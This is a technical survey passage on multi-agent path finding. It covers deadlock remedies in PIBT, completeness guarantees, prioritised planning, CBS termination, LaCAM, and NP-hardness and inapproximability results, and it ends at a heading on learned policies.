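This depends on how agent 1 breaks a tie, because a and d are equally far from its goal. If it backed into a instead, agent 2 would be in b and agent 1 would be in a dead end, the mirror image of the earlier situation. If agent 2 then backed into c, both agents would be back where they were two steps earlier. If the ties kept breaking this way, the deadlock would become a livelock.

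Okumura doesn't try to detect every case, because LaCAM's search can make up for the ones the simulations miss. On a warehouse map with 500 agents, the swap operation reduced the median number of search steps from 181,459 to 410, and the median running time from 18 seconds to half a second. With 100 agents, the simulations took more time than they saved.

*Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026) adapts PIBT to robots that need a time step for each quarter turn. A robot with permission to enter the next cell may spend the step turning, so its current cell doesn't become free when the robot behind expects it to. The paper uses a version of the swap operation for deadlocks and illustrates it with the same standstill and step into the side cell as in the junction.

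Tao and colleagues also describe a case in which agent 2 is at its goal and agent 1 needs to pass through. Agent 2 could step to one side, but the cell ahead of agent 1 scores better under the rule, so it goes there. That cell is also on agent 1's route, and agent 1 keeps pushing it along until agent 1 reaches its own goal. Here the result is only a long detour, but in worse cases two agents keep pushing each other and never finish. Tao and colleagues attribute the problem to the rule's lack of memory.

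Their remedy is a table that counts how often each agent has moved because a particular other agent pushed it. Once the count reaches a threshold, the pushed agent shuffles its preferences at random the next time. With 100 agents, the makespan without this remedy was 36 percent longer than with the best threshold on a warehouse map, and 29 percent longer on an empty grid. They chose a threshold of 2 because a threshold of 1 made agents leave good paths too readily on some crowded maps.

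In tests, the swap operation resolved most deadlocks but left some livelocks, while counting pushes alone raised the success rate only slightly. With both, the program solved every instance, including warehouse instances with 1,000 agents, which took under three seconds each. The earlier version, which had neither, solved 92 percent of the instances of that size.

Neither remedy would help the two agents on the five-cell ring. A pushed agent there has only one cell to go to, so shuffling its preferences changes nothing, and the ring has no cell with three neighbours where they could swap. Okumura and colleagues' own extension, PIBT⁺, handles such cases by running PIBT for as many steps as the longest of the agents' individual shortest paths, then passing the configuration to another algorithm. On maps with two-way edges, the combination is complete if the second algorithm is, because PIBT's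 moves can be reversed.

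## What a completeness guarantee promises

A complete algorithm is guaranteed to stop after a finite time, either returning a solution or reporting that none exists. *On the Completeness of Conflict-Based Search* (Walker and Sturtevant, 2024) treats the two cases separately because several well-known algorithms guarantee a result only when a solution exists.

A user of a complete algorithm can take "no solution" as a fact about the map, the starts and the goals, and respond by adding a side cell or removing an agent. Weaker guarantees support less:

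- Some algorithms find a solution if one exists but may run forever otherwise. Okumura calls them "solution complete". The user can rely on any plan they return, but after an hour without an answer can't tell a hard instance from an impossible one.
- Some always succeed on a certain class of instances. Outside that class, a report of failure means only that this method found nothing.
- Some ensure that each agent eventually arrives, as Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT) does on suitable maps. A warehouse manager can then count on every delivery, but not on having all the robots parked at closing time.

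### Planning one agent at a time

Prioritised planning dates from 1987 and is still among the fastest methods. It plans for one agent at a time, in a fixed order. The first agent takes a shortest path as if it were alone. Each later agent takes a shortest path that avoids collisions with earlier agents, including those that have stopped at their goals. The planner never revises a path, so k agents need only k single-agent searches.

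This fails in the junction whichever agent goes first. Suppose agent 1 goes first. Its only shortest path is a, b, c, so it is in b at step 1 and in c from step 2 on. Agent 2 starts in c, whose only neighbour is b.

- At step 1, agent 2 can't be in b, because agent 1 is there. It must still be in c.
- At step 2, agent 2 can't stay in c, because agent 1 arrives there. It can't move to b either, because the two would swap.

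Agent 2 has no legal move, so the planner reports failure. It also fails if agent 2 plans first, by the same argument with a and c exchanged. But the four-step plan solves the instance. In that plan each agent gives way once, agent 2 by waiting and agent 1 by stepping aside. The planner cannot find this plan because, under a fixed order, only the lower-priority agent gives way.

*Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) proves that some solvable instances can't be solved with any planning order, and that others can be solved with only one. The junction is an example of the second kind if agent 1's goal is d instead of c. The agents succeed when agent 1 plans first, because it goes straight to d and agent 2 follows through b to a. If agent 2 plans first, it heads for a and traps agent 1 there. Trying every order soon becomes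 impractical, since ten agents have more than 3.6 million possible orders. Even the right order may not be enough, because in another of the paper's examples the first agent has two equally short paths, and one of them leaves a later agent stuck.

*Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) points out that this incompleteness comes from the same design choice that makes the planner fast. The planner never revises a path once it has chosen it, which saves time but causes it to miss some solutions.

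### Why warehouses keep stopping places off the aisles

*Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (Čáp, Novák and colleagues, 2014) identifies two ways earlier agents can leave a later one without a path. They may have parked at goals that block its route, or, as in the junction, one of them may run into it before it can get out of the way.

Both problems can be solved if the instance is well-formed, meaning that every agent has a path from its start to its goal that avoids the starts and goals of all the others. Suppose the earlier agents have chosen paths that avoid the starts of all later ones. They will all have reached their goals by some step T. The next agent can wait at its start until then, because nobody passes through that cell. It can then follow its own path, which avoids the cells where the others have stopped. That path also avoids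 the starts of the agents that haven't planned yet, so the argument repeats for each of them. The planner looks for the fastest path for each agent, so most don't have to wait until T.

The proof requires agents to keep off the starts of those that plan later. Ordinary prioritised planning doesn't enforce this, so it can fail even on a well-formed instance. Suppose agent 3 starts in v, a cell whose only neighbours are u and w. Agent 1 starts in u, and its shortest path leads through v and w, though a longer route exists. Agent 2 crosses w at step 1. If agent 3 plans last, then at step 1 it can't stay in v because agent 1 enters it, can't move to u without swapping with agent 1, and can't move to w because agent 2 is there. Čáp and colleagues' revised version prevents this by treating the starts of later agents as walls. Ma and colleagues state the theorem without this requirement, but their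 proof also has each agent wait at its start, which is safe only if no other agent passes through it.

The revised method produces slightly longer paths and fails on some instances that the ordinary method solves. For example, suppose two agents in a single-file corridor both want to go east. The western agent has to pass through the other's starting position, so if it plans first, the revised method fails. The ordinary method would let both agents move east together.

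The junction isn't well-formed, because c is both agent 1's goal and agent 2's start. Many real places are well-formed. In a road network, drivers can get from any parking place to any other without crossing a third, and offices usually leave room to walk past an occupied desk. *From Theory to Practice* (Guo, 2025) gives an Amazon warehouse and a parking lot as examples. A simple, fast planner is enough once the places where robots stop for long are separate from the aisles, and the designer has to arrange that separation only once.

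When tasks keep arriving, agents also need somewhere to go between jobs. *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding for Online Pickup and Delivery Tasks* (2017) calls such a problem well-formed if the number of tasks is finite, there are at least as many stopping places outside the pickup and delivery points as there are agents, and any two stopping places (pickup and delivery points included) are connected by a path that passes through no others. With two agents and only one such place outside those points, an idle agent might have to park where the other needs to deliver.

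If jobs can start and end anywhere, the layout alone can't guarantee this. Čáp and colleagues suggest checking each new job before accepting it. The check looks for one path per robot around fixed obstacles, which is much quicker than planning all the robots' movements over time. If the check fails, the operator can reject or delay the job.

The main drawback of well-formedness is that it takes up floor space. In *Well-Connected Set and Its Application to Multi-Robot Path Planning*, Guo and Yu (2024) ask how many stopping places a map can hold if none may block the way between two others. The answer determines, for instance, how many cars a parking garage can hold. They prove that finding the largest such set is NP-complete. Guo's dissertation also includes a garage that gives up the open lanes to fit cars more densely and retrieves a car by shuffling the others around, as in a sliding puzzle.

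### When Conflict-Based Search doesn't stop

Conflict-Based Search (CBS) can run forever on an infeasible instance, such as the plain corridor a, b, c, because each constraint covers only one time step. An agent can always wait and collide a little later, so the search tree never stops growing.

A feasibility check keeps conflict-based search (CBS) from running forever on an instance that has no solution. *A Conflict-Based Search Framework for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2021) uses a polynomial-time test first and starts the search only if the instance has a solution. Walker and Sturtevant describe the usual advice as running a fast complete algorithm alongside CBS and stopping both if it reports that there is no solution. Either combination finds a solution if one exists and reports failure if none does.

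This doesn't help with versions of the problem that have no known fast test, such as those where agents have a physical size and moves take varying amounts of time. Large robots may be unable to get through a map that points could cross. One could stop CBS once its tree is larger than any solvable instance would need, but for the three-cell corridor that limit is on the order of 2¹⁶² nodes, or about 6 × 10⁴⁸.

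Walker and Sturtevant instead make CBS reject any plan in which the whole group returns to an earlier configuration. Removing such a loop always shortens the plan, so the rule never excludes an optimal one. With this rule, CBS stops on the corridor after expanding five nodes. The proof covers classical MAPF and versions in which all durations are ratios of whole numbers. Walker and Sturtevant add that the popular benchmark sets contain no unsolvable instances, so a planner that runs forever on such instances can still pass the usual tests.

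Searching through configurations avoids the problem because a configuration records where the agents are but not when. In the corridor, the agents can reach only three configurations, so the search ends once it has examined all three.

### LaCAM: one successor at a time

With many agents, though, a configuration has far too many successors for a search to generate them all. Okumura (2023), in *LaCAM*, generates them one at a time instead. The name stands for lazy constraints addition search, and the algorithm works as follows:

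1. Put the starting configuration on a stack.
2. Look at the configuration on top of the stack. If every agent is at its goal, trace the steps back to the start and return them as the plan.
3. Otherwise, take the next entry from that configuration's own list of constraints. The first entry is empty. Later ones fix the next cell of one agent, then of two agents, and so on until they fix everyone's.
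4. Ask PIBT for one successor that obeys the constraint. If this gives a configuration the search hasn't seen before, put it on top of the stack.
5. Go back to step 2. Remove a configuration from the stack only when its list is used up. If the stack is empty, report that there is no solution.

Okumura illustrates the algorithm with the four-cell junction. The table gives agent 1's cell first in each configuration.

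| Round | Configuration on top | Constraint | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a, c) | none | (b, c), new |
| 2 | (b, c) | none | (b, c) again |
| 3 | (b, c) | agent 1 in b | (b, c) again |
| 4 | (b, c) | agent 1 in c | none, because the agents would conflict |
| 5 | (b, c) | agent 1 in d | (d, b), new |
| 6 | (d, b) | none | (b, a), new |
| 7 | (b, a) | none | (c, a), the goal |

Round 2 is the deadlock that PIBT alone never leaves. LaCAM gets out by requiring agent 1 to be somewhere else, which in round 5 leads to the side cell and produces the four-step plan. Okumura chose the order of the constraints for the illustration, but the program tries them in random order.

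The completeness proof is a counting argument. With n cells and k agents there are at most nᵏ configurations, so the search can add only finitely many to the stack. Each configuration's list of constraints is also finite, and by its end the constraints have covered every possible combination of the agents' next cells. From (b, c), for example, agent 1 has four options and agent 2 has two, which makes eight combinations, five of them legal. Each combination fixes every move that PIBT would otherwise select, so the search has produced every legal successor. If this holds for every configuration, the search eventually reaches all those the agents can reach from the start. If the goal is among them, the search finds it, and otherwise the stack runs empty.

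This proof doesn't depend on PIBT's quality, but that quality matters a great deal in practice. When Okumura replaced PIBT with a simpler rule in which agents pick cells greedily in order of priority, LaCAM failed in most settings on a crowded test map. The guarantee still held, but the search tried too many bad configurations to finish in time.

Unlike PIBT on its own, LaCAM can also recover from a move that the agents couldn't undo, because it discovers the mistake during planning, before any agent has moved. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* applies it to vehicles that can't stop abruptly, so they may reach a position where a collision is unavoidable. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. *Solving Multi-Agent Sokoban via LaCAM* (2026) reports solving instances with more than 100 agents or more than 100 boxes within ten seconds,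 though instances with many boxes were harder, probably because of such dead ends.

### A finite search can still be too long

Okumura tested LaCAM, a complete algorithm, on six small, awkward instances from the original Push and Swap paper. LaCAM solved all six, while prioritised planning solved one and PIBT solved none. But completeness does not guarantee a good plan. On one instance, LaCAM's typical plan had a flowtime of 1,752, while the best possible was 121. LaCAM took 34 milliseconds to find its plan, and a search for the best one took almost 18 seconds.

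A completeness guarantee also sets no time limit on the search. Okumura built an instance in which pairs of agents have to change places in narrow corridors. LaCAM needed 128 rounds of search with one pair, 23,907 with two, and 287,440 with three. The number grew because the search kept revisiting configurations that differed in only one or two agents' positions. The swap operation that Okumura later added to PIBT removes much of this work.

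An infeasible instance is worse, since LaCAM has to search every configuration the agents can reach before it can report that there is no solution. A benchmark warehouse with 22,599 cells and 1,000 agents has roughly 22,599¹⁰⁰⁰ configurations, which is more than 4,300 digits long. LaCAM would finish in theory, but the linear-time test from pebble motion is a more practical way to check whether such an instance is infeasible.

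### Improving the plan while time remains

LaCAM\* keeps searching after it finds its first plan. It records every legal move it discovers between configurations, along with the best known route to each configuration. When it finds a better route to a configuration, it updates all the routes that continue from it. The user can stop it at any time and take the best plan so far. If it runs until the stack is empty, it has found every move between reachable configurations, and the best plan it has recorded is optimal.

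The proof works only for costs that the algorithm can add up move by move. Makespan qualifies because each joint move adds 1, but flowtime doesn't, because it depends on whether an agent will later leave its goal. LaCAM\* therefore minimises a substitute, sum-of-loss, which counts the steps in which an agent isn't resting at its goal. Suppose an agent arrives at step 1, rests until step 5, moves aside for another agent and returns at step 7. Its flowtime is 7, but its loss is 3, because the four steps of rest don't count.

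In 2023, LaCAM and LaCAM\* performed far better than earlier methods. LaCAM solved every test instance with up to 10,000 agents in a warehouse with aisles two cells wide, taking at most 30 seconds for each. LaCAM\* found a first plan within ten seconds for 99 percent of 13,900 benchmark instances, and all the failures were on one maze map. In *Engineering LaCAM*, Okumura (2023) then tested LaCAM\* on 800 instances with the largest number of agents the benchmark provides for each map, mostly a thousand. LaCAM\* solved them all within 30 seconds, while a leading incomplete method solved 64 percent. However, LaCAM\* improved its plans slowly, and on large instances they stayed well short of the optimum.

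By 2026 that had changed for makespan. In *LaCAM\* Variants for Minimizing Makespan in Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Idgar, Atzmon and Felner (2026) ran a later version on the 22,599-cell warehouse, with 50 instances for each number of agents and a 60-second limit, and it found a plan every time.

| Agents | Found a plan | Proved the makespan optimal | Proved the flowtime optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
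| 100 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| 500 | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 64% | 0% |

The makespan can't be lower than the longest of the agents' individual shortest paths. On a large map, only a few agents have paths that long, and the others can wait or take detours without delaying the finish. A plan often meets this lower bound, and the search can then stop. With a different search order, the program found optimal makespans for up to 3,500 agents on a city map. On small, crowded maps the bound is often too low, and a version of CBS did better.

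*A Lightweight Traffic Map for Efficient Anytime LaCAM\** (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes LaCAM\* as the state of the art, and notes that it examines every reachable configuration "unless terminated by a time limit". *Goal-Branching LaCAM* (2026) compares versions of the algorithm on maps where agents fill 60 to 95 percent of the free cells. It counts any run that exceeds 30 seconds or 5 gigabytes of memory as a failure, so a complete algorithm can fail on a solvable instance.

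### What the guarantees assume about the agents

| Method | Guarantee | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised planning | None in general | None | One search per agent, but may miss solutions |
| Revised prioritised planning | Finds a solution | Well-formed instance | Floor space for aisles, slightly longer paths |
| PIBT | Each agent reaches its goal at some point | Every pair of adjacent cells lies on a loop of at least three cells | Very little computing, but the agents may never all be home at once |
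| CBS | Finds a plan with the lowest flowtime | A solution exists | Exponential time in the worst case, and no end if the instance is infeasible |
| CBS with a feasibility check | Complete, with the lowest flowtime | A feasibility test for this version of the problem | The same exponential time, plus the test |
| Push and Rotate | Complete | Two-way edges, at least two empty cells | Plans that can be far from optimal |
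| LaCAM | Complete | Enough time and memory | Sometimes very poor plans |
| LaCAM\* | Complete, and eventually optimal for makespan or sum-of-loss | Enough time and memory | Slow improvement on large instances, except in makespan |

Except for PIBT, these methods normally use a central planner that knows the whole map and every agent's position and goal. All of them, including PIBT, assume that the agents obey. The guarantees concern the plan, and the agents reach their goals only if each one carries out its part. PIBT needs less central knowledge, but an agent must still leave its cell when a higher-priority agent needs it.

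A group without a central planner can still depend on both assumptions. In *Complete Decentralized Method for On-Line Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning in Valid Infrastructures* (Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner, 2015), each robot plans for itself whenever it receives a new job. The robots share a token, a record of everyone's planned movements that only one robot can hold at a time. The holder plans a route that avoids all the others, adds it to the record and passes the token on. In a layout where no stopping place blocks the way between two others, every robot completes every job. Some trips were up to 48 percent faster than when robots avoided each other locally.

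The proof assumes that no two robots have the same destination at the same time, and that every robot follows its recorded route precisely. No single robot is in charge, but each knows what the others will do and can count on them to do it. Agents that make their own choices may be less reliable. If agent 1 refuses to step aside at the junction, neither agent reaches its destination, even if a complete algorithm computed the plan.

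## Why the best joint plan is hard to find

Finding a solution to a feasible instance is easy on two-way maps, but finding the best one is NP-hard under every common definition of "best". Besides makespan and flowtime, researchers use total distance, which is the number of moves summed over all agents. Waiting adds nothing to this total, so the measure suits robots that use energy mainly when they drive. The four-step plan for the junction has a total distance of 6, because agent 1 makes four moves and agent 2 makes two.

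Sometimes no single plan is best by all of these measures. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (Yu and LaValle, 2015) describes three agents on a ring that must all travel in the same direction. If the long side of the ring is 20 steps, going clockwise gives a makespan of 21 and a flowtime of 43, while going anticlockwise gives a makespan of 24 and a flowtime of 32.

### From general graphs to trees

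*An Optimization Variant of Multi-Robot Path Planning Is Intractable* (Surynek, 2010) sketches a proof that minimising the makespan is NP-complete. *Structure and Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (Yu and LaValle, 2013) shows that minimising flowtime or total distance is hard too.

Their 2015 paper turns a 3SAT problem into a path-finding problem, as Nebel's proof for one-way maps does. Each variable has an agent that must cross a loop from left to right, along either the upper or the lower track. Each condition has an agent that travels from right to left. This agent can use the upper track of a variable's loop if making that variable true would meet the condition, and the lower track if making it false would. With m conditions, every agent's shortest path takes m + 2 steps.

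If the agent for x₁ takes the lower track, x₁ counts as true, and the upper track is free for the condition agents that need x₁ to be true. All agents can arrive at step m + 2 exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every condition. Otherwise, at least one agent has to wait or take a longer route. The paper's example has four variables and three conditions, so it has seven agents with five steps each. Determining whether these agents can finish with a makespan of 5, or a flowtime of 35, would solve the 3SAT problem.

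Nebel's agents can't turn back because the edges are one-way. Here the edges run both ways, but an agent that turns back arrives too late. Minimizing total distance imposes no deadline, so agents could take turns on a track. Yu and LaValle prevent this by filling the loops with agents, so each loop has to rotate one way or the other.

Later proofs covered maps that look more like real floors. *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs* (Yu, 2015) extended the results to maps that can be drawn without edges crossing. Banfi, Basilico and Amigoni proved in 2017 that minimizing makespan or flowtime is hard on grids with obstacles, and *Refined Hardness of Distance-Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Geft and Halperin, 2022) proved the same for total distance.

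Geft (2023) proves in *Fine-Grained Complexity Analysis of Multi-Agent Path Finding on 2D Grids* that, on such grids, it is NP-hard even to check whether every agent can follow a shortest path without ever waiting. This is the same as checking whether Δ = 0, where Δ is the lowest possible flowtime minus the sum of the agents' individual shortest paths. At the junction, Δ = 7 − 4 = 3. Geft also notes that the search tree of Conflict-Based Search (CBS) can grow exponentially with Δ.

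Finding the best joint plan is hard even on trees, which are maps without loops, although many problems that are NP-hard in general are easy on trees and a tree has only one direct route between any two cells. Researchers already knew this was true for minimising the makespan, and in 2026 two independent papers proved it for flowtime and total distance. *Tree-MAPF* (Koyfman, Atzmon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that bottlenecks alone can cause the difficulty, even when there are no alternative routes to choose from.

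They also found that if every agent on a tree has to stay on its shortest path and may only wait, a planner can decide in polynomial time whether a valid plan exists. The problem becomes hard when some agents have to leave their paths to let others through, because the planner must then choose which agents should leave.

### Stacks on a star

The other paper, *Hardness of Multi-Agent Path Finding on Trees* (Geft, 2026), proves that all three measures are hard to optimize even on a subdivided star, a map of single-file arms joined at one central cell. The junction is a star with three arms of one cell each. Geft's stars have many more arms, but the proofs for makespan and total distance need no arm longer than three cells.

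Agents in an arm behave like items in a stack, because the last one in has to be the first one out. Moving an agent between arms is like moving the top item from one stack to another. Geft first proves that stack rearrangement, the problem of rearranging stacks in the fewest moves, is NP-hard, and then extends the result to stars.

The proof starts from another NP-hard problem, the minimum feedback arc set. The goal there is to delete as few arrows as possible from a network of points and arrows so that no loop remains. Geft turns each point into an item and each arrow from X to Y into two more items, which force X to move before Y if every item may move only once.

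The smallest example has two points, X and Y, with an arrow in each direction. For the arrow from X to Y, item p starts on top of Y and has to go where item q is. Item q belongs on top of X. So X has to reach its goal before q can move, q has to move before p can take its place, and p has to move before Y can move. Items r and s do the same for the arrow from Y to X. The table lists each stack from bottom to top.

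| Stack | Start | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, r | empty |
| 2 | Y, p | empty |
| 3 | q | p |
| 4 | s | r |
| 5 | empty | X, q |
| 6 | empty | Y, s |
| 7 and 8 | empty | empty |

If each item moved only once, X would have to move before Y and Y before X. Six moves therefore can't be enough, but seven are:

1. r goes to stack 7, out of the way.
2. X goes to stack 5.
3. q goes on top of X.
4. p goes to stack 3.
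5. Y goes to stack 6.
6. s goes on top of Y.
7. r goes to stack 4.

Moving r an extra time has the same effect as deleting the arrow from Y to X. With n points and m arrows, the smallest number of moves is n + 2m plus the smallest number of arrows one has to delete. A fast way to find the shortest rearrangement would therefore also solve the feedback arc set problem.

Geft builds a path-finding problem by turning each stack into an arm and each item into an agent. Suppose the arms for stacks 1 to 6 are two cells long, with the bottom of each stack at the far end, and the two spare arms are one cell long. The six shortest paths then add up to 20 moves. Agent r has to detour into a spare arm, which adds two moves, so the lowest total distance is 22.

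For makespan, Geft places the agents in each arm as close to the centre as possible at both the start and the goal. When an agent leaves or enters an arm, the agents behind it in that arm move up or back at the same time. Only one agent at a time can be in the central cell. Seven stack moves keep that cell occupied for seven steps, and the last agent needs one more step to leave it, so the makespan is 8.

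An early detour delays more agents than a late one, so it adds more to flowtime. To even this out, Geft adds a long queue of agents that have to pass through the centre at the end. Any detour before then delays the whole queue, so it adds about the same amount to flowtime whenever it happens.

### Interchangeable agents

The problem becomes easy if any agent may go to any goal. At the junction, the two agents would not need to move, because they already occupy the two goal cells. The same is true in the plain corridor without d, where the problem has no solution if each agent has a fixed goal.

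*Multi-agent Path Planning and Network Flow* (Yu and LaValle, 2012) proves that interchangeable agents on a connected map always have a solution. If there are k agents and the longest distance from any start to any goal is L, they need at most k + L − 1 steps.

The proof relies on letting agents trade goals. Suppose one agent in cell u is about to cross to v, and another in v is about to cross to u. If they trade goals, each can follow the rest of the other's path, and neither has to cross the edge. This saves two moves, so a set of paths with the lowest total length never uses an edge in both directions, and agents on these paths never meet head-on.

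A planner can find the lowest makespan with network flow, the mathematics of moving as much as possible through a network of limited capacity. The planner makes a copy of the map for every time step from 0 to T, and connects each cell to itself and its neighbours in the next copy. Each cell in each copy can carry one unit, and a small addition to every connection rules out swaps. If k units can flow from the starts in the first copy to the goals in the last, all k agents can arrive by step T, and the units' routes are their plans. The planner can solve each flow problem in polynomial time, and it tries different values of T to find the smallest one that works.

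A similar calculation minimises total distance. In 2012 Yu and LaValle had no polynomial-time method for minimising the average arrival time, which is flowtime divided by the number of agents, but Geft's 2026 paper lists flowtime among the easy cases too.

When each agent has a fixed goal, a unit of flow that leaves agent 1's start has to end at agent 1's goal, so the planner must track a separate kind of flow for every agent. Finding such flows in whole units is NP-hard in general. Two agents that meet head-on also can no longer trade goals, so each still has to get to the other side.

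Two teams are enough for this to happen, even if the members of each team are interchangeable. In the 3SAT construction, the variable agents can form one team and the condition agents the other. An agent can trade goals only with its teammates, and the agents coming towards it are on the other team. Yu and LaValle describe a sharp jump in difficulty from one team to two.

For two teams on a star, Geft uses 3-Partition, the puzzle of deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums. The numbers 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 7, for example, divide into 4 + 4 + 7 and 5 + 5 + 5. Each number becomes a stack of that many red items, which must make way for the same number of blue ones. At the start, there is room elsewhere for 15 red items. Emptying the stacks of 4, 4 and 7 fills this room exactly and opens 15 places for blue items. A full stack of 15 blue items can then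 move into those places, which makes room for the next 15 red ones.

If the planner instead starts with 4, 5 and 5, only 14 places open up for blue items. One blue item has nowhere to go, and the remaining room for red items is too small to empty another stack, so some item has to move twice. Deciding whether every item can move at most once is therefore NP-hard, even though it doesn't matter which red item ends up where.

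A designer can reduce opposing traffic. Yu recommends changing the map so that fewer agents share the same paths in opposite directions. Geft's analysis of grids also suggests that this can help. If agents may move in only two directions, such as right and down, a simple form of prioritised planning finds a plan with no waits or detours whenever one exists. With three directions, deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard.

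### How close a fast planner can get

A planner that can't find the best plan quickly might still get close to it. An approximation algorithm guarantees, for example, that its plan's makespan is at most a certain multiple of the lowest possible makespan. *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Payload Transfers and the Package-Exchange Robot-Routing Problem* (Ma, Tovey and colleagues, 2016) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 4/3 for makespan unless P = NP, meaning that every NP-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time.

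The proof uses a version of 3SAT in which each variable appears in exactly three conditions. Each variable x has two agents, one for "x is true" and one for "x is false". Each agent can reach its goal in three steps, either along a private path or through a cell it shares with the other agent. Both would be in the shared cell at step 2, so only one can take that route. That agent's statement counts as true, and its private path stays free.

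Each condition also has an agent, with a three-step path for each statement that would meet the condition. Each of these paths crosses the private path of its statement, so the condition agent can arrive by step 3 only if at least one of those statements is true.

All agents can finish by step 3 exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. They can always finish by step 4, because the variable agents can take their private paths while the condition agents wait one step and then cross behind them. No agent can finish before step 3, so the lowest makespan is either 3 or 4. An algorithm that guaranteed a makespan less than 4/3 times the lowest would have to return a 3-step plan whenever one exists, so it could tell the two cases apart and solve 3SAT.

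Tan and Grastien (2025), in *Inapproximability of Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problems*, prove the same limit in a different way and add several others. With two types of interchangeable agents, the factor rises to 3/2, because it is already hard to tell a makespan of 2 from one of 3. They also ask how many agents a planner can get home if it can't get all of them there:

- If agents have only three time steps, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 662/665 of the highest possible number of arrivals, or about 99.5 percent.
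- If the map has one-way edges and there is no time limit, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 57/64, or about 89 percent.

Both limits again assume that P ≠ NP. The figure for one-way maps comes from a limit for 3SAT, where no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy more than 7/8 of the largest number of conditions that can be satisfied together. In Tan and Grastien's construction, some agents represent conditions, and each of these agents can reach its goal only if the planner's choices satisfy its condition.

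These figures are ceilings on what an algorithm can guarantee for every instance, not predictions of how many agents will arrive in a typical one. The ceiling for three time steps is so high that it hardly matters in practice. If 665 agents could arrive, it rules out only a guarantee that at least 663 of them will.

The 4/3 limit also allows weaker guarantees, such as a makespan of at most ten times the optimum. *Coordinated Motion Planning* (2019), by Demaine, Fekete and colleagues, gives a polynomial-time method for rectangular grids without obstacles. The makespan of the plans it produces is at most a constant times the longest distance any agent has to travel. No plan can finish in fewer steps than that distance, so the makespan is always within a constant factor of the optimum.

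### Few agents and short plans

NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with the total size of an instance, but a large map with three agents may be easier than a small one with thirty. Parameterised complexity separates the effect of a parameter k, such as the number of agents, from that of the input size n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k if some algorithm solves it in f(k) · nᶜ steps, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on k and f can grow arbitrarily fast. Such an algorithm can handle a very large map when k is small. Researchers believe that no such algorithm exists for a problem that is W[1]-hard in k, much as they believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

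*Exact Algorithms and Lowerbounds for Multiagent Path Finding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimising the makespan is W[1]-hard in the number of agents, but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents and the makespan together. For any fixed number of agents, a planner can search all configurations in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the number of agents. On a map with 10,000 cells, two agents have about 10⁸ configurations and five have about 10²⁰.

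A simple randomised method shows why a short makespan helps. Suppose k agents can finish within T steps, but nobody knows how. For each time step, the method randomly assigns every cell and edge to one agent, and only that agent may use it. Each agent can then look for a path on its own, because paths that respect the assignment can't conflict.

A joint plan uses at most k(T + 1) cells and kT edges, counted separately at each time step. The random assignment gives all of them to the right agents with a probability of at least 1 in k^(k(2T+1)). The expected number of attempts is therefore at most k^(k(2T+1)), which does not depend on the size of the map. For two agents and four steps, this bound is 2¹⁸, or 262,144. For ten agents and twenty steps it is 10⁴¹⁰, so the method is useful only as an explanation.

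A short makespan doesn't by itself make the problem tractable, because it is NP-hard even for a makespan of 3. Having few agents does help on grids without obstacles, where Geft reports a result by Eiben, Ganian and Kanj that minimising the makespan is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents alone.

### From hard planning to failed coordination

These theorems show that optimal coordination is NP-hard, but it doesn't follow that AI agents will fail to coordinate, even if they can't solve NP-hard problems quickly.

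Finding the best joint plan is hard in the worst case, meaning that if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails to find the best plan for some instances. The instances in the proofs are logic puzzles built out of corridors, and a real warehouse may contain nothing like them. Ren, Ewing and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, note that some instances are much harder to solve than others, and treat the gap between theory and practice as an open research problem. In the warehouse tests, for instance, LaCAM\* proved most of its makespans optimal.

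NP-hardness limits a central computer that sees the whole map, or a human dispatcher, just as it limits AI agents. Central planners still route thousands of agents, so NP-hardness does not by itself make coordination fail. Separate agents have additional problems, because each may see only part of the map and has to act without knowing what the others will choose, but the hardness proofs don't depend on these problems.

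Agents usually succeed without the best plan, but the conclusion also requires that they fail without it. If they all reach their goals a little later than necessary, they have still coordinated, and a plan for that is easy to find on two-way maps where a solution exists.

The argument is more convincing when arriving late counts as failure. If all agents must reach their goals by step 3, a four-step plan is useless, and no fast planner can always tell whether a three-step plan exists. The argument is also somewhat convincing for one-way maps, where finding any plan at all can be NP-hard.

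Hardness does explain wasted time, because agents in a large, crowded group often have to start moving before anyone can compute the best schedule. A better plan would remove some of their waiting and detours, but for some instances no fast method will find that plan.

Deadlock has causes other than the difficulty of finding the best plan. Ma and colleagues mainly study robots that can exchange packages with a neighbour. Every instance then has a solution, and a planner can find one in polynomial time, even in a corridor where robots with fixed loads could never pass each other. The 4/3 limit still applies, so the best plan remains hard to find even when nothing can block a package permanently.

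At the junction, by contrast, anyone can work out the two best plans by hand, but agents can still deadlock, or collide because they picked different plans.

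## Learned path-finding policies

Most of the planners described so far use the whole map to choose every agent's moves. The learned policies in this section are neural networks that take one agent's surroundings as input and output a probability for each of its five possible actions. Each agent runs its own copy of the network, so the computation per agent stays about the same as the group grows, but the agents are not guaranteed to reach their goals.

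### Training one network for every agent

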